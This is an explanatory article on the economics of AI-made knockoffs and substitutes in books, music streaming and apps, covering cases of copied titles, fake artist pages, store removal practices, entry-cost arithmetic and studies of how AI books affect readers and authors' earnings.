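# The economics of AI-made knockoffs: books, music streaming and apps when copying costs almost nothing

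## What is parasitic derivative content, and what changes when it costs almost nothing to make?

Parasitic derivative content consists of works, such as books, recordings and phone apps, that earn money mainly by borrowing the name, content or audience of existing works while adding little of their own. The practice is much older than generative AI, the software that produces text, sound, images or code from a written request. But copyists used to have to write the book, record the song or program the app themselves, or pay someone who could, and that expense limited the number of copies. Generative AI has removed most of that expense.

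The American writer Sarah Kendzior (2026) described a typical case from the book trade in September 2026. Someone was selling a "biography" of her under the name of an author who does not exist, and by her account the text was her own book, *The Last American Road Trip*, copied almost word for word. She then received an AI-written email from a fictitious publicist who wanted to work for the fictitious author. The technology journalist Joanna Stern says AI-made knockoffs of her book also keep appearing in Apple's bookstore, according to *Apple Books apparently has the same knockoff problem as Amazon* (Mirchandani, 2026).

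In music, copyists often use an artist's name without copying the songs. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026), a reporter testing a loophole, made a track called "Riding High" with one simple prompt to the music generator Udio. He then released it on the official Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band, without the band's knowledge. A fraudster who did the same would collect royalties from every fan who clicked. *Gemma Hayes on becoming a victim of AI fraud* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how fraudsters passed off music as the songwriter's own.

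In the best-known case of app copying, several developers put copies of Wordle on Apple's App Store in January 2022 under the same or nearly the same name. Wordle was a free word game that ran only in a web browser, and Apple took the copies down. The developers didn't need AI, because Wordle is simple enough for one programmer to rebuild quickly. AI coding tools let one programmer do the same with more complicated apps.

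### Direct copies and AI-made substitutes

Each of these is a direct copy, a knockoff of one identifiable book, artist or app. Much of what AI adds to online stores consists of AI-made substitutes, which copy no single original but compete for the same buyers. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, the South African romance novelist Coral Hart has published about 370 novels since February 2025. She uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for different parts of the work and sells under more than ten pen names. No particular author can claim that one of these novels is a copy of her book, but other romance writers may still sell less because of them.

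The difference matters in practice because a direct copy has an identifiable victim, who can complain to the store and show it the original for comparison. Authors who merely compete with a substitute cannot ask a store to remove a book for being in the same genre.

"Parasitic" is a judgement, and many AI works do not deserve it. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, cited in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), 45 percent were using AI to assist with their work. A novelist who writes a better book by planning chapters with a chatbot is not being parasitic. Even books that AI wrote in large part can please readers. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,419 self-published genre novels through an AI detector (software that estimates, with some rate of error, whether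 AI wrote a text). One book that the detector estimated to be more than a quarter AI text had sold 80,431 copies. This is decent evidence that people wanted the book, but weaker evidence that they would have wanted it had it been labelled as containing AI text, since none of the books in the sample disclosed whether they did.

The boundary is also less clean than the two definitions suggest, because a novel can evidently draw on a great many books without being a knockoff of any of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each successful book consisted of rare expressions, those that appear in at most five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that such expressions covered about 45 percent of the text in the top-selling books with substantial AI text.

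### When it pays to list one more work

Reimers and Waldfogel treat a new book as a decision about entering a market: the creator writes it if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. They count personal satisfaction among the benefits. For a producer who cares only about money, and who has to reckon with a store's rules, the condition looks like this:

expected revenue > cost of making + cost of listing + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

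The right-hand side is the entry cost. The penalty might be losing one title, or losing the whole account and the income from every title in it.

Authors who choose the higher royalty option on Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, earn 70 percent of what remains of the list price after a delivery charge of 15 cents per megabyte, with a minimum charge of one cent (*Digital Book Pricing Page*, 2023). The option covers ebooks priced from $2.99 to $12.99 in the US store (*eBook List Price Requirements*). A $4.99 ebook with a very small file therefore earns its author about $3.49 a copy.

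Suppose the writing, editing and cover cost $2,000. The producer needs about 573 sales to get the money back. If AI brings the cost down to $5, two sales are enough. That figure is plausible. Reimers and Waldfogel quote a company that promises customers a finished book in under 30 minutes, and half an hour of work at $10 an hour costs $5, though software subscriptions would add a little.

According to Krass, Hart produced 200 novels in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per title. If each copy had earned $3.49, the average title would have brought in about $870. That would be a loss of about $1,130 on a book that cost $2,000 to make, but a profit of about $865 on one that cost $5.

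Listing already costs almost nothing. According to Amazon's *Earn more with us*, Kindle Direct Publishing is free to use and paperbacks are printed only when somebody orders one, so authors pay nothing upfront and hold no stock. Once production is nearly free as well, little remains in the condition except the penalty. A producer who does not fear a penalty should list anything with the slightest chance of a sale, up to the store's upload limit.

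Some producers seem to work this way. Bill Johns has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to produce ten new ones a week, which Krass says is the most Amazon allows. Some of them have never sold a copy. If each book had cost $2,000 to make, the losses would have ruined him. At $5 a book, a producer who lists ten a week spends $2,600 a year on 520 titles and recovers the money with 745 sales, however unevenly those sales are spread across the titles.

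Entry is also limited because each new title divides buyers' spending further, which lowers expected revenue per title. But entry stops only when that revenue has fallen to the cost of entry. When entry cost $2,000, it stopped early, but at $5 it continues until the average new title earns about $5.

A direct copy needs no advertising because the audience is already looking for the original, so its expected revenue is higher than a substitute's for the same effort. It is also more likely to be penalized, since somebody has a reason to report it. How much more likely depends on whether anyone acts on the report, and in the streaming case Maiberg found that neither the platforms nor the distributors (the firms that deliver recordings to them) took responsibility.

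### Payment per sale and payment from a pool

A knockoff's effect on other creators' income depends on how the store pays them. When the store pays per sale, an ebook's author gets a set share of the price each time a customer buys it. If a knockoff sells to someone who would never have bought the original, the original's author loses no income.

A shared royalty pool is a fixed sum that a platform divides among works according to their share of all plays or pages read. Most music streaming services use one, as does Amazon's reading subscription, Kindle Unlimited, which was renamed Kindle+ in October 2026. Amazon announces the size of its fund every month, and each author's share depends on how many pages subscribers read for the first time. Each page read in a knockoff makes every other page worth slightly less. An author can therefore lose money to a book that none of her readers has opened,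 and the loss is divided among so many authors that she is unlikely to notice it.

A book that nobody opens takes nothing from the pool. Because payment depends on recorded reading or listening, pools attract artificial streams, which are plays that bots or paid accounts generate to collect royalties, with no real listener. The same fraud would lose money under payment per sale, because the fraudster would have to buy his own book and would get back only 70 percent of the price.

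The same ebook can earn under both systems at once, from buyers and from subscribers.

### Who loses and who gains

An original loses most directly when a buyer ends up with the copy instead. Sometimes the buyer is confused, like a fan who plays "Riding High" thinking it is by the band Lathe of Heaven. The band then loses a play, and perhaps some goodwill if the fan blames it for the song. Sometimes the buyer knowingly chooses another book because it is cheaper or will do just as well. Confusion comes mostly from direct copies, while substitutes can draw buyers away without deceiving anyone.

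Dilution means that each work receives less because works multiply faster than the money or attention they share. The clearest case is a royalty pool, because its total is fixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also apply the idea to book sales, reasoning that if titles multiply faster than readers' spending and the places in the bestseller ranks, the average book gets less of both.

Search also gets harder. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Fortune that a book by a little-known author might not even show up among related titles, because so many AI-generated books match the same keywords (Rogelberg 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*). Unlike the other harms, this one probably falls mostly on unknown authors. Readers can find a famous novelist by typing in her name, though knockoffs may appear alongside her books. An unknown novelist attracts few knockoffs but depends on readers coming across her work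 by chance. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam 2025) models a market for images where searching takes buyers effort. Extra products can congest the market enough to shrink it, but buyers also like a large assortment and search more when they see one, so the effect can go either way.

Buyers gain because they value variety. A reader who wants a kind of romance that no publisher offers may get one from Hart. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, can rise even while authors' incomes fall.

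A copy can benefit the original by drawing attention to it. Someone who finds a clone of a game may look for the real one, and someone who reads a bad summary may turn to the book. This only happens if the copy leads people back to its source, which direct copies can do but substitutes hardly can.

### Two older arguments about cheap entry

Economists were arguing about whether markets attract too many producers long before AI. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied a market where each firm pays a set-up cost to enter and then competes with the others. They compared the number of firms that choose to enter with the number that would be best for buyers and sellers together. When all the firms sell the same product, the effect of one more firm on total welfare is:

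the entrant's profit + (number of firms × (price − cost of one more unit) × change in each firm's output)

If existing firms sell less after the newcomer arrives, the last factor is negative. Part of the newcomer's profit is then only a transfer from its rivals, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing. The transfer is a gain to the newcomer but not to society, so too many firms enter. In their simplest example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The losses are smaller than those numbers suggest, at 7.8 percent of the market's potential surplus in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second.

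But if buyers like having different products, a newcomer creates some value that it cannot collect as revenue, and too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that either too many or too few firms can enter, depending on the shape of demand. They also note that too few will enter where entry raises the sales of existing firms, which happens when a clone advertises the original.

A direct copy is close to pure business stealing, since it adds almost no variety. AI-made substitutes both take business and add variety, so theory alone cannot determine whether their net effect is positive or negative. It has to be measured. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was an early attempt to measure such effects, using data from 135 American metropolitan areas.

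Mankiw and Whinston show that as the set-up cost approaches zero, the welfare loss from excess entry vanishes, even though the number of excess firms can grow without limit, provided that competition drives the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit. Online stores often prevent that. Amazon's minimum list price for an ebook is 99 cents and its 70 percent royalty starts at $2.99, while the delivery charge can be a single cent. Mankiw and Whinston also give an example in which prices stay up: firms behave as a cartel, total output never changes, and newcomers keep arriving until set-up costs have used up all the profit. In that case, half of the potential surplus is lost however small the set-up cost becomes. A royalty pool loosely resembles this cartel, since a fixed sum draws in producers until their combined spending uses it up. Buyers in the model also know what they are buying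 and find it without effort, so confusion and clutter would add to the loss.

The case for cheap entry rests on how badly people predict hits. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) examines recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as digital tools cut costs. In its model, a song is released if its backers expect its revenue to exceed the entry cost. Because they predict revenue badly, some songs that look too weak to release at the old cost turn out to be very popular, so each extra release has a small chance of being a hit. If backers could predict revenue perfectly, a lower entry cost would add only songs that earn less than every song already on the market, and listeners would gain little.

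Aguiar and Waldfogel used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate that tripling the choice of songs adds nearly 20 times as much consumer surplus when success is hard to predict as it would under perfect foresight. They are cautious about the absolute size of the gain and more confident of the ratio, though the ratio depends heavily on how unpredictable success is. New artists and independent labels took a growing share of the bestsellers, which suggests that listeners could still find the good songs, at least after a tripling.

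It is uncertain how far this argument applies to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that AI changes the quality of new releases as well as their number. If releases double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, the 100th-best book of the month improves if quality is spread as before, but not if the extra thousand are all poor. They treat which case holds for AI-made substitutes as an empirical question. The argument hardly applies to direct copies, because copyists usually wait until a book or band has found its audience, when its appeal is already known.

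## What does a direct copy cost the author or musician it imitates?

A direct copy can take sales from the original author or musician, harm their reputation, and make them spend time and money getting it taken down. Authors have described how fast copies appear and how hard they are to remove. But the authors in the cases below could not say how many sales they had lost, because only the store has records of who bought the copy and what they searched for.

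### When copies appear and what they sell for

Marie Arana spent years researching *LatinoLand*, a book about Latinos in the United States published in February 2024. According to Limbong (2024), in *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books*, she looked it up on Amazon the day after its release and found a "summary" by someone named Clara Bailey directly below it. Bailey was selling a number of such summaries.

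Some copies go on sale before the original does. Weeks before the tech journalist Kara Swisher published her memoir *Burn Book* in 2024, her wife found a biography of Swisher on Amazon with a fake portrait on the cover. Around the time of release, a search for "Kara Swisher book" returned the memoir first and then 16 books about her by other people, all less than three months old, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. Andrew Shaffer's colouring book of literary cats came out on 11 February, six days after a knockoff with nearly the same title, according to the publishing analyst Jane Friedman. Wilkins's *Amazon Caught Peddling AI Slop Version of Cory Doctorow* reports that knockoffs of Doctorow's *Enshittification* were on sale within a day of its release, and that one was there days earlier.

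A knockoff that comes out before the real book can't contain much of it unless the copyist has obtained an advance copy. It borrows the title, the author's name and the publicity. Friedman thinks copyists aim for the first days of publication because a book is most visible then. Lost sales are also likely to hurt most in those days, since early sales can put a book on a bestseller list, which brings in more buyers.

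Knockoff books vary widely in price. In *A Slop Publisher Sold a Ripoff of My Book on Amazon*, the reporter Joseph Cox describes paying $4.99 for a "summary" of his book *Dark Wire* that cut each chapter down to a few pages. Joanna Stern's *I Am Not a Robot* went on sale on 12 May 2026, according to NetGalley's *I Am Not a Robot*. Within days she found ten AI-generated imitations on Apple Books, most priced at $9.99 and some as high as $20.99, she wrote in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026). The real book costs $32 in hardcover, according to Publishers Weekly's *I Am Not a Robot*.

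Kevin Roose, a former New York Times columnist, found a knockoff of his book *The AGI Chronicles* one day after its release in October 2026. The knockoff was credited to "K. Rose", cost $24.69 against $30 for the original, and came second in Amazon's search results, after the real book (Landymore 2026, *Kevin Roose's Buzzy New Book About the AI Industry Immediately Duplicated*).

A knockoff's price and title suggest how much the author loses. Somebody who pays $24.69 for *The AGI Chronicles* by K. Rose almost certainly wanted Roose's book, so Roose probably loses one sale for each knockoff sold. Buyers of a $4.99 book with "summary" in capital letters on the cover probably know what it is, and might never have bought the full book.

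### What is inside them

The closest copies could replace the original for a reader who doesn't care about the prose. According to the Authors Guild, a trade group for American writers, Stephanie Land, who wrote the memoir *Maid*, acquired a 180-page "biography" of herself, written in the first person, that reworded virtually every sentence of her book. Sarah Kendzior's case was similar, but the copyist reworded very little. 9to5Mac's *AI fakes a growing problem on Apple Books* (2026) quotes a passage in which Stern wrote that a summary by one of her imitators, "Sophie Mercer", closely followed the chapters and structure of her book.

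Some knockoffs contain almost nothing of substance. In August 2025 an unknown author, "John Crane Miller", published a biography of the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill on Amazon. The 90-page hardcover cost $26.99. Hill found that it mixed widely available facts with remarks that could apply to anyone, and that it described at length a coffee-making ritual it credited to her but which is her husband's. According to Kaspersky's *Into the rabbit hole*, Miller also claimed to have read her childhood diary, and had published biographies of nine other American journalists in the same week.

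The biography of Hill did not condense any of her books, so it is hard to see which sale she lost, but it could still lead readers to believe false things about her. Jane Friedman worried about this in 2023, when someone published several books on Amazon under her name. She told Limbong that a potential customer who read one of the fakes would look for help elsewhere. She earns most of her money from newsletters and classes, so book sales would not show that loss.

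### Musicians: who gets the royalties

A copyist can sometimes put music straight onto an artist's own streaming page, as the reporter who released "Riding High" did to the band Lathe of Heaven. In July 2025 a fan congratulated the English folk singer Emily Portman on her new album, *Orca*, which she had not made. Portman told BBC News that the song titles were uncannily close to ones she might have chosen. She complained, and by her account Spotify took three weeks to remove the album. A second one soon appeared under her name. The credits falsely named Portman as performer, writer and copyright holder, and listed the producer as Freddie Howells, whom she had never heard of.

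Streaming services pay royalties to whoever delivered the recording, usually through a distributor. Portman therefore earned nothing when fans played *Orca*, even though the credits named her. The service can also withhold the royalties. The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify in July 2025, and that December listeners found AI versions of its songs there under the name King Lizard Wizard. Spotify removed them after press reports and said it had paid no royalties on them.

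The dance track "I Run", by the British act Haven, spread on TikTok in the autumn of 2025, and many listeners mistook its AI-processed vocal for the singer Jorja Smith. Streaming services removed it after complaints from the record industry, and Haven released a new version with a human singer. Smith's label, FAMM, then asked publicly for a share of the royalties. Because the track didn't use anyone's name, Smith had no fake artist page to report, and listeners who thought they were hearing her had no credit or artist page where they could find out otherwise.

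A musician like Portman probably loses little in direct royalties. A play earns well under a cent, so ten thousand mistaken plays would cost her less than $100. Three weeks of complaints, and fans who think a bland album is her latest work, could easily do her more harm.

### How a copy gets removed

Amazon allows AI-generated books but forbids those that infringe intellectual property, have misleading descriptions, or contain content that is "typically disappointing" to customers. The company says it also detects violations itself but has not said how. Still, in the cases authors have described, Amazon usually removed the copy after a complaint, which depended on somebody noticing it. Swisher heard about hers from her wife, Hill from an acquaintance, Portman from a fan and Friedman from a reader. Hill's biography had been on sale for nearly a year by then.

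Amazon has a separate rule for summaries and workbooks, which it calls companion books. It has not banned them outright because those with a good deal of their own analysis can be lawful in the United States. Some years ago the Authors Guild persuaded Amazon to require a conspicuous notice, on the cover and the listing page, that the book is a summary, not a substitute for the original. In early 2024, after AI had increased the number of such books, Amazon stopped accepting them apart from "limited exceptions for guides with positive reader engagement". Amazon's guidelines, as Friedman later quoted them, also bar the sale of companion books outside the US without the copyright holder's written permission.

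In *AI stole my book and sold it online*, Lyz Lenz describes a series of AI-generated workbooks that reduced her 249-page *This American Ex-Wife* to bullet points. Joanna Stern thinks Amazon has become better at handling copies of bestsellers, but Mendes reports in *AI-generated knockoffs of Joanna Stern’s book keep appearing on Apple Books* that Stern could still buy two workbooks based on her book there in 2026. Amazon has since removed both.

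Authors have a harder time complaining about a copy that uses their name but none of their text. In 2023 Amazon asked Friedman, on its complaint form, which of her works the fake books had infringed. They had infringed none, because the text was new and only the name was hers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* (2023), she posted about the books on social media and got them off Amazon within a few days, but they remained on Goodreads, Amazon's book-review site, where volunteer librarians manage most of the records. She then hired a lawyer to trademark her name so that she could join Amazon's brand registry, which offers trademark owners "proactive protections".

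Well-known authors can bypass the form. Swisher emailed Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and many of the fake biographies were gone within about a day. The journalist Byron Tau wrote to Amazon's press office about a 17-page biography of himself, and it soon disappeared. Clara Bailey's summaries disappeared after Limbong's employer, the American broadcaster NPR, asked Amazon about her. A reporter for Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, sent Amazon a list of children's biographies that looked AI-generated, and the company had removed 198 of them by the time the article came out. All of Miller's biographies vanished after Hill posted a review asking to speak to the author, though it is unclear whether Amazon or Miller took them down.

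A complaint from a famous author or a newspaper probably reaches an employee who can compare the two books and decide. Other authors can ask the Authors Guild to pass on their complaints if they are members. The publicly known cases come mostly from journalists and bestselling authors, so typical removal times are probably longer than the ones above.

New copies often appear after old ones are removed. Apple quickly took down the ten copies of Stern's book in May 2026, but a month later there were at least three new ones, which later disappeared too. One of the fake Swisher books was by a "Cheryl D. Stackhouse". After it was gone, Amazon still had dozens of other titles under that name, most of them supposed biographies of famous people. Amazon says it suspends accounts "when patterns of abuse warrant it".

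If the store removes a title but leaves the account alone, the copyist loses only that title's future sales. An ebook that cost $5 to make and earns $3.49 a copy recovers that $5 after two sales, possibly before the original author finds it. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, told Limbong that by the time Amazon finds out, the copyists have "already made some money" and moved on.

### Imitating a named author's style

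Most of these books are bad, which gives the originals some protection for now. Friedman told Limbong that their generic prose gives them away, and that human hacks would "do a better job being bad". A 2025 experiment gives reason to doubt that this protection will last.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen, and wrote up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o for each, training it further on that author's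 books alone. They left out the passages that the writers and models were to imitate.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When the models were given only instructions, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers already leaned towards AI on quality. After fine-tuning, the writers chose the AI excerpt an estimated 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent for likeness to the author's style, compared with 70 and 80 percent among general readers. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from the instructed models but only 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned ones.

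Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. At $3.49 a copy, the generated text would break even after 24 sales and the commissioned manuscript after 7,164. The true difference is smaller because the $81 covers only raw text, which somebody still has to turn into a coherent novel.

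The readers compared the AI's writing with another writer's $75 imitation, not with the work of Atwood or Rushdie themselves. Many people might prefer a good AI pastiche to a human one and still prefer the real author to both. The readers also saw no prices or labels, and 450 words is too short to show whether a plot holds together. But the models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The result does weaken the idea that a distinctive voice protects established authors because a machine can't reproduce it.

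In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which excerpts they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and they saw the technology as a threat to their income.

None of the book copies described above needed anything this elaborate, because a title and a name were enough to reach buyers. A fine-tuned imitation would matter more in cases like Friedman's, because a reader who buys a competent fake under an author's name may never find out, and so never complain or ask for a refund.

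### Do the originals lose sales?

Authors and their organisations mostly assume that copies take sales from them. Swisher said she had written to Jassy, "You're costing me money", and the Guild holds that such books "siphon off" sales. At least some knockoffs do sell. A biography of the activist Charlie Kirk, published in February 2025, became an Amazon best seller after he was killed that September. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand* quotes Hill's estimate that it probably sold thousands of copies before Amazon removed it. The copy of Roose's book was Amazon's "#1 New Release" in human-computer interaction, while the Kindle edition of the real book was the third-best seller in that category. But the new-release list covers only recent titles in one narrow category, so a few sales may be enough to top it. The copy had no reviews, and neither do many others,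 which suggests that most of them fool few people.

Suppose a knockoff of a $30 hardcover sells 300 copies before the store removes it, and 200 of the buyers wanted the original. An author on a typical 10 percent royalty would lose $600. Ten such knockoffs would cost her $6,000, which is a lot for most authors. If her publisher paid her an advance that the book never earns back, she loses nothing directly and the publisher bears the loss, though weak sales may lower her next advance. These figures depend almost entirely on how many copies the knockoff sells and what share of its buyers wanted the original, and no author has either number.

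If the copy sends new readers to the original, the gain could even outweigh that share. In *Counterfeiters: Foes or Friends?* (2014), the economist Yi Qian found a similar effect among Chinese shoe brands after the government shifted enforcement away from footwear in the 1990s and counterfeits spread. Sales of the brands' most expensive authentic shoes rose because the fakes advertised the brand, while sales of their cheapest shoes fell because buyers bought the fakes instead.

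Free copies of old books also seem to have helped sales of the printed editions. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (2023), Nagaraj and Reimers studied books from Harvard's library, which Google scanned over several years. Google worked largely in shelf order, so a book's scanning date had little to do with its popularity. Printed editions sold better once a book was free to read online, apparently because more people discovered it.

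Neither finding transfers easily to a knockoff in launch week. People see counterfeit shoes on other people's feet, but hardly anyone sees what ebook someone else is reading. The Harvard books were old works out of copyright, many of them forgotten, and the free version was the book itself. The copy of *The AGI Chronicles* appeared to people who had already typed in the title, so it could do little to make them aware of the book. A cheap summary like the one of *Dark Wire* is more likely to help the original, since somebody might read it to decide whether to buy the book. But Qian's result for cheap shoes suggests that a copy hurts sales of an original that costs little more than the copy.

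Comparing sales of copied and uncopied books would not show what a copy costs the author, because copyists pick books that are getting attention. The copied books would probably sell better, making the copies look harmless or even helpful. Sales also fall after the first weeks whether or not anyone copies the book.

A better test would use the dates when stores remove copies. With daily sales of the original and its copies, a researcher could check whether the original sells more after a removal than similar books released in the same week. Chakrabarty and colleagues have already matched AI detection to sales records for self-published fiction, and researchers could do the same for knockoffs if somebody first compiled a list of them. Stern's book would be a useful first case because Apple removed copies twice while the book was also on sale at other stores, so sales there could serve as a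 comparison.

Amazon or Apple could measure lost sales more accurately by hiding suspected copies from a random half of the customers who search for a title, then comparing how many in each half buy the original. Refund records would also help. A customer who returns the copy and buys the original the same day clearly mistook one for the other. If the customer returns the copy and buys nothing, the author may have lost that sale for good.

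## Has the flood of AI books reduced what human authors earn?

Authors usually can't tell when they have lost a sale to an AI-made substitute, so researchers have to look for such losses in data on the whole market. Two teams did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books gave readers somewhat more to choose from, while human-written books stayed as numerous and as popular as before. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without any AI text earned less per title than similar novels had two years earlier.

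People who self-publish genre fiction, such as romance and thrillers, probably earn less per book than they did in 2023, and AI is probably part of the reason. But across all ebooks, the loss to human authors is still too small to show up in the data.

### How many of the new books AI wrote

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's advanced search page to count the English-language ebooks released each month in 30 categories. The total rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. By the same measure, releases rose 6.9-fold in sports and outdoors and 5.3-fold in self-help, but fell slightly in education and teaching.

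Most of the increase in books did not show up in official records at first. American copyright registrations for written works rose only from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the codes that identify books in the trade, fell between 2023 and 2024. Self-publishers on Amazon often don't register copyright or get an ISBN. The number of new ISBNs has since risen. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count of more than 3.5 million self-published American titles in 2025, up 38.7 percent from the year before.

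To find out how many new books AI had written, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through the AI detector Pangram. They counted a title as an AI book unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human-written. The share of AI books was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025.

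Pangram labeled almost no books as AI-written before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human prose for AI. Its later estimates of the AI share also nearly match the share obtained by counting every release above the 2022 level as an AI book. This implies that people still write roughly as many books as before and that AI accounts for nearly all the growth in releases.

Detectors can still miss AI text. Their accuracy depends heavily on how the text was produced, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of customer reviews that accuse books of being AI-written. A preview also covers only the opening pages, so a book whose first chapter is human-written and the rest AI-written would count as human.

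### What readers made of them

Amazon does not release sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's success by how many customers had rated it. They call this "quality", meaning whatever makes people buy a book, not literary merit. When they compared the number of ratings with outside estimates of ebook sales, the correlation (both in logarithms) was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. That is good enough for comparing large groups of books but not individual titles.

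A book from 2020 has had far longer to collect ratings than one from 2025. To compare books of different ages, Reimers and Waldfogel counted the ratings of about 330,000 books on 6 February 2026 and again on 5 April. They used the change to estimate how fast books of each age gain ratings, then projected each book's total to six years after release.

AI books did much worse than human-written books, averaging about 6 ratings in the sample against about 82, though many of the human-written books were older. Among books from the same category and month, the expected number of ratings after six years was 61 percent lower for AI books. Their average score was also lower, at 4.22 stars against 4.46, even though they cost about half as much.

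Much of this gap comes from who uses AI. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by authors who were already publishing. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. Reimers and Waldfogel could follow the same author from book to book in eight smaller subcategories. In 2025, AI books there received about 78 percent fewer ratings than human-written ones, but only about 29 percent fewer than other books by the same author. The same-author gap was about 35 percent in 2023, so it seems to be shrinking as the models improve.

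The average popularity of new books can fall while the number of good books rises. The average new book became less popular after 2022, but so many more were released that the 500th most popular release of the month in a category had more readers than its counterpart a few years earlier. But in the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement among the 100 most popular releases per category and month, and in the May revision they found none among the top 200.

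The January version also includes sales estimates for these positions. The 100th most popular book of the month in its category sells an average of 2,291 copies in its first five years. The 1,000th averages 397, although half of the books in that position sell 57 or fewer. The improvement is therefore mostly in books with a few hundred buyers. Readers gained some decent choices further down the list but no additional bestsellers.

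The average popularity of human-written books was roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, and the number of them at each level of popularity was about the same in each year from 2022. Authors already active before ChatGPT's release published more books from 2024 onward. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) add in the abstract of the latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that these authors' output of books without AI text has been stable, so their additional books contain AI text.

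### What the extra choice is worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the value of the extra books with a nested logit, a standard economic model of how people choose among many products. They assume that every American has ten chances a year to pick a new book, and each time picks one of that year's releases or none. They infer a book's appeal from its share of all these choices, using projected ratings in place of sales.

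The model also needs a number, σ, for how easily one book replaces another. If σ is 0, nearly everyone who buys a new book would otherwise have bought nothing. If it is close to 1, nearly everyone would otherwise have bought a different book. They took a value of 0.443 from their own earlier study of Amazon reviews. Consumer surplus is then proportional to:

ln(1 + S^(1 − σ))

S is the total appeal of all the books on offer, and each book contributes to it in proportion to its sales. The value of AI books is the difference between the surplus calculated with all of a year's books and the surplus calculated with only the human-written ones. AI books raised the surplus by 0.44 percent in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025.

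AI books were 52.7 percent of 2025 releases, but a 7.23 percent gain in surplus implies that they received only about 12 percent of the ratings. Without them, S would be about 88 percent as large. Raising 0.88 to the power 1 − σ = 0.557 gives about 0.93, so surplus is about 7 percent larger with AI books than without them. The logarithm hardly changes this result, because people turn down most of their ten chances.

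The answer depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI books. The gain in 2025 is 9.82 percent if σ is 0.25 and 3.19 percent if σ is 0.75.

In January, before they had run an AI detector, the same economists had estimated readers' gain by comparing all books released in 2020–2022 with all those released in 2023–2025. If the later period had produced only as many books as the earlier one, they estimated, readers would have been 13 percent worse off, because the average book was less popular. With the actual increase, from 3.6 million books to 6.7 million, readers were 21 percent better off. Tripling the earlier number, to reflect the pace of late 2025, raised the estimated gain to 53 percent.

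To simulate that tripling, they drew books at random from everything released in 2023–2025. This method multiplied popular human-written books along with the AI ones, even though human output had barely grown and most of the additional books had few readers. By May they could tell human and AI books apart and remove only the AI ones, which gives a much better estimate of what AI contributed.

The change of comparison explains only part of the drop. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which publishes the working paper, still uses the January comparison but puts the gain at roughly 5 percent for the actual increase and 10 percent for a tripling. Reimers and Waldfogel also changed how they project the ratings of recently published books, which may explain the rest. The working paper's newest abstract describes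 the gain as modest but gives no figure.

The model assumes that readers can ignore bad books without any effort. The blog Conversable Economist states the same condition, saying that a wider choice of middling books is a modest social gain if the low-quality ones are easy to ignore. If readers have to sort through AI books to find something they like, the true gain is below 7 percent and might be negative.

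### What genre novels earn

Ratings cannot show what authors earn. Chakrabarty and colleagues had better data for that, because one of the five largest American publishers gave them the daily sales, price and sales rank of about 500,000 ebooks, which make up at least 95 percent of the ebook copies sold on Amazon each day.

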